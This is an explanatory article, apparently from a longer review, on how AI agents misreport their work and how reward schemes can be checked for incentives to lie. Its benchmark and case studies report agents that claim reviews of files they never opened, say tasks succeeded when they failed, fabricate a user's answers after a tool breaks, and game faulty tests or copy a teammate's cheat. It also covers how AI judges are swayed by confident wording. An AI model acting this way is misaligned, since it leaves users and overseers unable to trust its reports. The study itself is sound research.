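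"Pressure" threatens a bad consequence. In one task, an editor warns that missing the deadline means failure and possible replacement. "Incentive" offers a benefit, such as a better ranking. "Opportunity" weakens the checks, for example by telling the agent that the system only confirms that all the attachments are there. "Conflict" sets two demands against each other, as when a department wants an insurance assessment to keep its original conclusion despite new evidence.

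The first three correspond to terms in the honesty condition. A threat makes admitting failure worse and a reward makes success better, so both widen the reward gap, while weaker checks lower the probability of detection. None of the three includes enough numbers to calculate whether lying has a higher expected reward than honesty.

Xu and colleagues tested nine models released between late 2025 and mid-2026. Another model, Claude Fable 5, classified each record by whether the agent had misrepresented what happened. In a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts matched the combined judgement of human volunteers 97 per cent of the time. The table gives unweighted averages over the nine models.

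| Type of task | Deceptive with routine instructions | Deceptive with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with several stages | 31% | 87% |

With an inducement, every model became more deceptive in every type of task, but by very different amounts. On long tasks, the deception rate rose from 3 to nearly 100 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.5, from about 2 to 48 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 58 to 83 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Grok therefore looks far more honest than Opus with routine instructions, but less honest with an inducement. A principal who tests models only with routine instructions could choose the wrong one.

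Xu and colleagues found less deception in coding tasks, where running the code can expose a false claim. The higher chance of being caught could explain this, although the tasks differ in many other ways. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. With an inducement, Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 68 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 36 per cent of tool tasks. Some of that difference may reflect cheating rather than misreporting, because the coding category counts agents that exploit the tests as well as those that make false statements.

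These averages combine all four inducements, so they don't isolate the effect of a threatened penalty. The inducements may also work in different ways. An agent told to preserve the original conclusion could read that as an instruction to hide the new evidence, and would then be misreporting more out of obedience than self-interest. Even so, the size of the change suggests that ordinary workplace language can make a model much less honest.

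### Calculation or wording

To maximize its expected score, a model would use the stated penalty to work out how confident it must be to answer, estimate its chance of being right, and compare the two. Models can do each of these steps when asked, but they don't reliably act on the result. In one test by Mohamadi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 faced an ambiguous question about salaries, with a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer. It noted both the ambiguity and the penalty and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", but then gave an incorrect figure.

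The models in the SimpleQA experiment came closer to weighing gains against losses, since they abstained more at higher thresholds. Kalai and colleagues also described the same rule as a penalty for errors instead of a credit for abstaining, and a small test suggested similar performance. A model that responded only to wording might have treated "penalty" and "credit" differently, as people often do. But Kalai and colleagues also told the models in the rules how confident they should be before answering, so a model could get a higher score by following that advice, without working out the threshold from the gains and losses.

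Training a model at a penalty of 10 makes it cautious by making confident errors less likely. The model can reach the right threshold this way without calculating it, whether or not it can interpret the rule. Training one model to adjust to whatever penalty the user states is harder.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on maths problems, choosing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across five models trained separately, each with one of these penalties. The single model behaved much like one trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, though the constant-penalty model scored slightly better.

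A model that ignored the number in the prompt would receive the same average reward as one trained at 3.6, so it could still learn a reasonable level of caution. To do better, it would have to learn five levels of caution and when to use each, and training only partly taught it this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar attempt that put a confidence threshold in the prompt, but according to Mohamadi and colleagues, that model didn't adapt to the threshold either.

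Changing the size of the stakes in the prompt also had almost no effect on the behaviour of Bańka and Chudziak's simulated trader, played by GPT-4.1. But in DECEPEVAL, a few sentences about deadlines or rankings changed the models' behaviour a great deal, even though they gave no numerical stakes. This may be because models learn from text in which people under pressure hide their failures, so a threatening editor makes hiding failure more likely whatever the payoffs are. If so, the honesty condition is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a penalty in a prompt, even if it is a good guide to what training with that penalty will reward.

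## False reports of success by AI agents

An AI agent that works with files and programs leaves a log of its actions, so researchers can compare its final message with what it did. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) retells a case from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

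A final report is an *overclaim* if the agent reports work that the log shows it didn't do. An overclaim is falsification only if the agent knows that it skipped the work. The definition of an overclaim leaves out intent because a log shows what information the agent had but not how the agent interpreted it.

### Reviews with unopened files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures overclaiming on OverclaimBench, a set of five long but feasible tasks. In one, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and in another it vets a set of mathematical proofs. In the other three, it looks for problems in computer code, for example to decide whether a payments service is ready to release. The prompts include a request for the agent to explain how it scoped its review, but none of the threats or inducements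 that made agents more deceptive in DECEPEVAL.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as opened if the log contained even one line found only in that file. By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared what the agent delivered with the list of unopened files. The agent misled the user in 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs: it claimed a complete review in 52.8 per cent and did not mention the gap in 27.5 per cent. The table shows how eight of the models reported their incomplete reviews.

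| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
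| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Claude Opus 5 misled users least often, in 59 per cent of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna most often, in 96 per cent. The ranking depends on whether omissions count as misleading. Grok rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the files it had skipped, so its users were about as likely to be misled as Fable's.

In runs where agents read less than a tenth of the material, they falsely claimed a complete review about as often as in runs where they read nearly all of it. By contrast, the students whom Cadsby and colleagues paid for reaching a target lied most when they were close to it. An agent can claim in its final message to have read everything using the same few words, however much it skipped.

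Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each task to test whether the unread files mattered. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4 per cent of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent. The difference came from what the agents had read, not from the false claim itself. They reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it and 1.8 per cent of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8 per cent, partly because many of these admissions came in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But someone who reads an admission knows that the review needs finishing.

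These rates describe only demanding reviews. The researchers made the tasks long and scattered the evidence across files because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler material. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the comparison between models less fair.

In a further 1,200 runs, six models either had to use subagents, which do part of a task and report back to the main agent, or were not allowed to. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. Among the reviews still incomplete, the share that misled users rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100 per cent for the GPT models. The rise is hard to interpret, because subagents may have finished the easier reviews and left the harder ones incomplete.

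### Claims that a task succeeded

An agent can do everything it describes and still be wrong about the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Advani calls this *false success*. The term covers both lies and honest mistakes, in which the agent doesn't know that its action failed.

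Advani measured false reports of success on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and shopping. Some agents finish by recording either success or failure in a database, and the benchmark separately checks whether they did the task. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8 per cent) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded outcome. Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success and any run that stopped without recording an outcome, so this isn't the share of all failures. The models were old and included GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

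Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were tested on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They falsely reported success in 45 per cent of the airline tasks they failed and 47 per cent of the retail tasks they failed, but in only 3 per cent of the telecom tasks they failed.

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also check and change things, such as settings on a phone. This makes a false claim more likely to be detected. The agent also learns from the customer's replies that the problem persists, so it is less likely to be honestly mistaken. Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more benchmarks of this kind.

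Companies often use a second AI model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench and scored each by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of five prompts or with the full task specification.

The judges rated a task as more likely complete, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the log contained confident closing phrases such as "successfully", whether or not the task was complete. This was not their only weakness, because every judge still scored 0.65 or below with the one prompt of five that hid the agent's closing message. AppWorld agents write no closing message, and there the best judge scored 0.54. The judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as evidence of success.

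A simple program that counts words and phrases scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it hadn't seen. It was trained on thousands of labelled runs, which gave it an advantage over the judges. Even so, its score suggests that false reports have a recognisable style, and that this style makes AI judges more likely to accept them.

### Giving agents a way to report failure

An agent might invent an answer because nothing in its instructions allows for failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple case in which a model has to use a tool to look up a value, such as a bank balance, and the tool returns nothing usable. The honest reply is that the lookup failed.

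Most of the tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It misreported in 10 per cent of cases with a neutral prompt, 14 per cent with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's result, and 25 per cent with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a software framework for building agents. These figures include false excuses, such as a claim that the model isn't allowed to see account balances. Unsupported values alone account for 8 to 25 per cent.

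The form of the failure mattered more than the prompt. When the tool returned an error, the model almost never misreported. When the tool indicated success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, the model misreported up to 45 per cent of the time with the second prompt. Some of these replies may have been mistakes, since the researchers also counted cases where the model repeated a garbled value or read missing data as zero.

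Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to declare the lookup either "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Misreporting fell from 97 of 688 cases to 6, although the rewards had not changed. The sentence may work because it gives the model a legitimate way to report failure, or because it makes the model examine the tool's response before answering. It is easy to add, and none of the nine agent frameworks the researchers audited includes instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails.

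An option to abort seems less reliable if the agent can ignore it. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave these problems to AI agents and told them not to tailor their code to the tests. If an agent couldn't complete the task as specified, it could write "ABORT" and explain why. Tailoring code to the faulty test makes a failure look like a success, much as a false report does.

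Vaid mainly measured how often agents cheated. This doesn't show how often they took the exit, because an honest agent could also submit correct code and let it fail. The clearest evidence on the exit comes from Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate had cheated and that the teammate's work had been accepted.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, behaved very differently. It cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone. When its instructions added that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams without that sentence. Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A note from an honest teammate that had taken the exit made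 little difference to agents that saw a cheat, as 78 of 84 cheated with the note and 81 of 84 without it.

The option to admit failure and the ban on cheating were the same throughout, so that option isn't enough when an agent has reason to think that cheating will pass. Sethi and colleagues had more success with a declaration that the model had to make every time. Making the declaration compulsory may explain the difference, but the tasks and models also differed, and neither study compares a compulsory declaration with an optional one.

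### Evidence from ordinary use

Benchmarks can exaggerate a problem if researchers design them to provoke it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, instead examines about 8,600 real programming sessions. Transluce used an AI judge to look for "overselling", which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the log supports. Overselling is broader than overclaiming because it includes saying that a web page works without having been able to view it.

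The judge found overselling in 34.7 per cent of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and 5.7 per cent of Transluce's own. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's. The two collections involved different users, tasks and models, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The judge counted a session even if the agent later corrected itself, but it may have missed some cases because it was worse at detecting omissions than false statements.

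In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user using a broken tool. Sixteen times, the tool reported that the user had answered but returned no answer. Each time, the agent made up the user's answer and saved it in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from. The tool's failure resembles the most dangerous condition in the tool-failure experiment, where the tool indicates success but returns nothing usable.

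User complaints show that people notice false reports, but not how common such reports are. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent mishandling a task. In 10.3 per cent of these, the agent had reported actions that it never took. One user discovered that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so.

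People post about problems that annoy them, which excludes any they never discover. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the kinds of failure they considered most serious were the ones they thought hardest to notice. Counts of complaints may therefore understate how common the most serious false reports are.

Developers also look for this behaviour in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or safety reports, that it publishes with its Claude 5 models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in programming work.

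A system card may not predict what a particular user will see. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 misrepresented their work far more than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He gives them unusually long and difficult tasks, often with nobody watching, and thinks this explains part of the difference. Another possible reason is that a fixed set of tests gets easier for models as they improve, while users give them harder work.

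### The apparent-success hypothesis

Greenblatt suspects that training has taught models to pursue *apparent success*. When a task is hard to check, the grader has to judge by how the result looks, so training may reward hiding gaps in the work over admitting them. He thinks current models have more likely picked up a jumble of habits that scored well, and he doesn't think they are following a plan to deceive people.

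The honesty condition gives the same prediction. Suppose a grader awards 1 point for a review it believes is complete, 0.3 for an admitted partial review and nothing for a false claim it exposes. The reward gap G is 0.7 and the extra sanction X is 0.3, so an agent scores higher on average by overclaiming unless the grader exposes at least 70 per cent of false claims. If an admission also scores nothing, the grader has to expose every false claim to remove the incentive.

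Greenblatt's main evidence is his own observation of the models. They tended to skip difficult parts of a task where an omission would be hard to notice. Some cited time limits that didn't exist. He required the agent to write a sentence confirming that the work was complete before it could stop, and it sometimes wrote the sentence when the work was incomplete. These are one researcher's impressions and what colleagues told him, and he says he often couldn't tell whether a failure came from a lack of honesty or a lack of ability.

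Other evidence fits the hypothesis without proving it. Advani found that confident wording can sway an AI grader, but did not study the graders that developers use in training. Vaid's agents cheated more after reading what the system would accept, but that information was in the prompt. Smyth and colleagues mention a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks. Such tasks take more effort to do, but claiming to have done them takes no extra effort.

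The most direct support for the incentive explanation comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by o3, an earlier model, on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change but still misled users in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs. The training may have been too narrow to carry over to file reviews, or the graders may never have been the main cause. We can't tell which without a version of GPT-5.6 that skipped this training.

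Smyth and colleagues point out that training could produce overclaiming even if no grader was ever fooled. If every training task was short enough for the model to finish, the model always did the work, reported it done, and was rewarded. Nothing in training taught it that the report should depend on the work, so it may also report completion on a long task where it stops early. Better checking would help if graders reward false claims, but if the training tasks are all easy to finish, developers would need to add some that the model can't finish and reward it for saying so.

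### Other explanations

An agent may report success falsely because it has lost track of what it did. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and on long tasks the software may replace older parts of the log with a summary. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached this limit. But the files in each OverclaimBench task fitted within every model's limit, and most incomplete reviews were still misleading. Greenblatt also found that when he asked an agent whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't, so it had the information, although the question may have prompted a check it wouldn't otherwise have made.

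Lost information is a better explanation when subagents do the reading, because the main agent may see only their summaries and could unknowingly repeat a false claim. But when Smyth and colleagues banned subagents, the GPT models still misled users in nearly all their incomplete runs, so subagents' summaries can't explain those results.

Models may also imitate the text they learned from, in which people reporting on finished work seldom list what they left out. If this were the whole explanation, models that learned from similar text should overclaim to a similar degree. OverclaimBench found large differences in how much they overclaim, and also in how they do it, since Grok left gaps in its work unmentioned while Claude made false claims. Some of this variation could come from the software around each model, because each developer's models ran in its own. But four models from other developers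 all ran in Claude Code, and their overclaiming rates still ranged from 65 to 85 per cent. The differences among those four must have another cause, such as the text they learned from, their later training or their ability.

Unclear instructions might explain some of the omissions. An agent asked to review a codebase could reasonably search for likely problems without opening every file, and might not treat the unopened files as a gap to report. But unclear instructions would not excuse claiming to have read files that it never opened, and about two thirds of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench contain such claims.

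As an explanation for misreporting, the lack of a way to report failure has the strongest experimental support, because Sethi and colleagues removed most misreporting by adding one. It fits the OverclaimBench results less well, because those prompts asked the agent how it had scoped its review. This gave the agent a chance to mention unopened files, but it did so in only one in five incomplete runs.

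A different explanation is pressure to save computing power. Nolan quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that developers train models to solve problems using little computing power, which can conflict with what users ask for. In April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become lazy, which Anthropic attributed partly to an attempt to make the model more concise. Such pressure could explain why an agent stops early, but not why it then claims to have finished, since an honest report such as "I read 11 of the 80 files" is as short as a false one.

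More than one of these causes may apply. For example, a habit of saving effort could lead an agent to stop early, and a history of lenient grading could lead it to hide that it stopped.

### How to test the role of training

The studies of agents' reports measure how finished models behave without changing the reward used in training, so they can't establish that the reward caused the false reports. OpenAI's confession training did change the reward and made a model's account of its work somewhat more honest, but that doesn't show how the dishonesty arose.

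A developer could test whether grading causes overclaiming by training several copies of one model on the same tasks and changing only the grader. The first grader would see only the final report, and the second would also compare it with the log. The third would make the same comparison but give partial credit for an admitted gap. The developer would then have all the copies do the same long reviews, with the same prompt and software. If the copy trained with the first grader overclaimed more than the others, the difference in grading would be the likely cause, and repeating the training several times would help rule out chance.

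The copies might also finish different amounts of each review, which would make their incomplete runs hard to compare. To avoid this, the developer could give every copy the same half-finished log and ask only for the final report. But a model may be more candid about work it can tell isn't its own.

Developers could also test versions of a model saved at different stages of training. If overclaiming comes from imitating human text, it should be common before reinforcement learning. If it comes from lenient grading, it should increase during reinforcement learning, and fastest where graders check least. Developers could test the honesty condition by varying the share of reports that the grader compares with the log.

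Researchers without access to training can test the other explanations. Just before an agent writes its report, they could show it a list of the files it opened, to restore any information it had lost. They could also tell the agent that a complete review means opening every file, or require it to name any it left unopened. If one of these changes eliminated most overclaims, users would have a practical remedy, but lenient grading could still be the underlying cause, because a model that has learned to look successful may still answer a specific question truthfully.

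## How to check a reward scheme

Before anyone files a report, a designer can find many incentives to misreport. Most checks need only the payoffs and a few estimates, so it makes sense to do those first. The other checks need a trial or records of what reporters did.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair faulty software. A grader gives the agent 1 point for a report of success that it accepts, −0.5 for an admitted failure and −1 for a false report of success that it catches. It catches 70 per cent of false reports. These scores look sensible because success scores highest and a caught lie scores lowest.

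### Write down every payoff

The first step is to list what each report earns after each outcome.

| Outcome | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Success | 1 |
| Not repaired | Success | 1 if it passes, −1 if caught |
| Not repaired | Failure | −0.5 |
| Repaired | Failure | Not stated |
| Either | None | Not stated |

An agent that knows it failed averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 if it lies and scores −0.5 if it admits the failure. Lying therefore scores better, even though the grader catches 70 per cent of lies. The reward gap is 1.5 and the extra sanction is only 0.5, so the grader must catch at least 75 per cent of lies to meet the honesty condition.

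The designer hasn't decided what reward to give in the last two rows, but the training software will record some number anyway. If it records 0 for a run that ends without a report, an agent with a hopeless task does best by stopping without reporting.

Published research often leaves out details needed to check a reward scheme. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to teach cars to drive, and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described how it scored the car, when a run ended, how long each time step lasted and how much it discounted later rewards. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the researchers.

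### Find the best report at each belief

The agent may not know whether its repair works. If it thinks the chance is p, and the grader accepts every true report of success, reporting success earns an average of

p − 0.4(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.4.

If a report of failure always earns −0.5, reporting success is better even when p is zero. The agent then reports success whatever it believes, so the company learns nothing from the report.

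The designer could raise the score for an admission to −0.2, or lower the score for a caught lie to −2.

| Scheme | Lying after a known failure | Admitting it | Detection needed | Confidence above which reporting success pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.4 | −0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| Admission at −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 60% | 14% |
| Caught lie at −2 | −1.1 | −0.5 | 50% | 29% |

With either change to the reward scheme, an agent that knows it failed does better to report the failure. But an agent that maximizes its average score and thinks its repair has a 30 per cent chance of working still does best to report success.

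### Compare indifference points with what the principal would accept

The 14 and 29 per cent in the table are *indifference points*, the probabilities at which two options score the same. Knox and colleagues use such points to work out how much risk is worth taking under a given reward. They compare a safe option that is always available, such as leaving the car parked, with a gamble that may end well or badly.

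One of the rewards they checked comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, who trained a simulated car to cross an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds, that a crash happens halfway across, and that a parked car waits out the 20-second time limit. The three scores are then:

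- safe crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If p is the chance of crossing safely, driving and parking score the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores better than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5 per cent of its trips, or about one in six. At that rate it completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward accepts a collision every 110 metres.

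The exact figure depends on the assumptions. If a parked car lost nothing, the acceptable crash rate would fall to about 7 per cent, which is still far too high. To require 1,000 kilometres between collisions, the designer would have to raise the penalty for a crash from 10 to about 90,000.

A penalty that large could teach a car that never moving is safest, much as the model trained at an error penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

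For the repair agent, the designer could ask how many needless admissions the company would accept to avoid one false report of success. If the answer is nine, the agent should report success only when it is at least 90 per cent confident. Neither repair comes close to that threshold. If an admission scores −0.2, a caught lie would have to score about −16. It may be easier to ask the agent for a probability and set its reward with a proper scoring rule.

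Many principals will struggle to name such a number. Knox and colleagues used American crash records as a rough guide to the risks people tolerate. They also suggest assigning every result a monetary value, since governments already do this for some of the hardest cases. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million.

### Look for the faults that Knox and colleagues found

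Indifference points are the third of eight "sanity checks" that Knox and colleagues propose. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a method instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers had shaping rewards |
| Preference order | A clearly worse course of events that scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
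| Indifference points | More risk than people would accept | All 9 rewards accepted more crashes than drunk teenagers have, on a rough estimate |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One minor case, and no disastrous ones |
| Missing attributes | Results that don't affect the score | Not counted; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | One result that counts twice | Not counted; collision and repair costs can overlap |
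| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the system behaves well | All 8 papers whose researchers described the process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Shaping rewards are hints about how to do a task, such as a bonus for staying in the middle of the lane. These hints can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In a scheme that rewards reports, a bonus for describing many tests would be a similar mistake, because the agent can describe tests it never ran.

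The preference check is the easiest. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, a car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points if it is destroyed in a collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 501, and a parked car scores 0. A designer who rewards reports could compare the reward for an agent that reads 11 of 80 files and says so with the reward for one that reads 11 and claims to have read them all.

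Partial credit needs a similar comparison. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward for progress gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway as to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

Trial and error is especially risky when the designer judges a scheme by reading the reports, because the designer may stop adjusting it when the lies become convincing rather than when the reports become honest. Knox and colleagues also warn that a reward adjusted during short training runs may have different effects in longer ones. They accept trial and error when observing a system teaches the designer something new about the designer's own goals.

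The review covers driving papers from before 2022, and deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement. Many of the scores rest on assumed speeds and distances, although Knox and colleagues don't expect other reasonable assumptions to change the overall result.

### Vary the detection rate

The 30 per cent pass rate for false reports is an estimate. If the designer gave the grader 100 reports known to be false and it accepted 30, the true rate could easily be between 22 and 40 per cent. Raising the score for an admission to −0.2 deters false reports only if fewer than 40 per cent pass, so the evidence barely supports that change. Lowering the score for a caught lie to −2 works if fewer than 50 per cent pass, and making both changes works if fewer than 60 per cent pass.

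The average share of false reports that pass can also hide tasks on which lying is easy. For example, 5 per cent might pass when the grader can run the code, and 55 per cent when it can only read a description. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the average is 30 per cent. If only one of the two repairs is made, an agent that can tell the tasks apart does best by lying on the second kind.

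Testing a check with known false reports is useful only if they resemble the lies that the agent will produce. Training favours whatever passes the check, so the share of false reports that pass tends to rise. One way to prepare is to have other AI models search for ways to cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that such a search found 323 of 1,968 programming tasks open to cheating. Running a suspected exploit is a better test than asking a model about it. The paper cites a study in which an AI judge identified malicious code changes with only 55.4 per cent accuracy.

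### Score simple policies

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Calculating the reward that a few simple policies would earn can reveal faults that comparing individual reports would miss, such as a reward for not trying.

Suppose the repair agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time if it works on the task and never if it doesn't, and that working lowers its score by 0.5 points because the developer penalizes long runs. The table gives the average score for each policy, with the best in each column in bold.

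| Policy | Original | Admission at −0.2 | Caught lie at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't work, claim success | −0.40 | −0.40 | −1.10 |
| Don't work, admit failure | −0.50 | **−0.20** | −0.50 |
| Work, report honestly | −0.40 | −0.22 | **−0.40** |
| Work, always claim success | **−0.34** | −0.34 | −0.76 |

Under the original scheme, the agent's best policy is to work and then claim success whether or not it succeeded. Raising the score for admitting failure to −0.2 stops the lying but makes giving up at once slightly better than working. Lowering the score for a caught lie to −2 makes working and reporting honestly the best policy.

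A smaller increase in credit for admissions can still work. If a caught lie scores −1, any score between −0.4 and −0.25 for an admission rewards both effort and honesty. If a caught lie scores −2, the range widens to between −1.1 and −0.25, so a small error in the designer's estimates is less likely to matter.

If the agent had only a 5 per cent chance of success, the company might prefer it to give up early and say so. The designer has to decide when an attempt is worth making, then check that the scores favour trying in those cases and stopping in the others.

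Every score in the table is below zero, so if a run without a report scores 0, not reporting scores higher than all four policies. In the scheme that scores a caught lie at −2, adding 1 to the score for each report would fix this, because honest work would then score 0.6. The differences between the scores for reports would stay the same.

Penalties that are large compared with the usual rewards can also suppress effort. *RLNVR* (2025) describes training a model on unverified feedback and warns that when penalties accumulate, a model may learn to avoid losses by being less creative instead of improving its work.

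The weakness of this step is that a designer can score only the policies they think of. Training may find others.

### Run a small trial

People and models don't always choose what the scheme rewards most, so the next step is to test how they respond to it. To test a model that is already trained, the designer can put the scheme in a prompt. Trying several wordings helps, since the wording can affect the response more than the stated penalty does. If the scheme will be used in training, testing it in a prompt isn't enough.

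*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robots trained on scores from Robometer, an AI model that judges camera images. Training a robot on these scores to open the middle drawer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 percentage points more often. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate without clearly increasing how often the robot opened the wrong drawer.

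When Robometer compared a success with a failure, it scored the success higher about 85 per cent of the time. But most of the failures were obvious because the robot had hardly moved anything. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain this with the rule that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Testing the rule requires only a sample of the system's behavior before training, and the rule's predictions held in all nine studies where they tried it. The repair agent's false reports of success average −0.4, and the admissions of failure they would replace score −0.5, so the rule predicts more false reports.

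A short training run gives stronger evidence. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems whose tests it could fool. An answer that passed scored 3.5 and one that failed scored 0.5. A more reliable check examined about a third of the passing answers, and any it caught fooling the tests scored −2.5. The reward gap and the extra sanction are both 3, so the honesty condition requires the check to catch at least half the cheating.

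When Li and colleagues chose answers to check at random, 36 to 56 per cent of answers still involved cheating late in training, as the condition would suggest. But cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps when they prioritised checking problems on which few of the model's attempts had passed. Their training method compares attempts at the same problem, so cheating gains most when the other attempts fail. The result therefore depends on which answers get checked as well as on the average detection rate.

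They also tried random checks with a much larger penalty on a second set of problems. The penalty was large enough to satisfy the honesty condition, and cheating fell. But the model was 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than one trained with targeted checks, apparently because rare, heavy penalties made training more erratic. All of these results depend on the more reliable check being right.

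During a trial, the designer also needs a measure of success that doesn't affect the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small model that had to replace a series of digits, while a grader checked only the last two. The model's reward rose while its answers got worse. With a correction based on checking every accepted answer in full, 97.2 per cent of the model's answers were right, compared with 95.2 per cent when only a quarter of the accepted answers were checked.

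Good results in a short trial may not last. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which real performance improved along with the reward for a while, then suddenly collapsed.

### Compare reports with records after release

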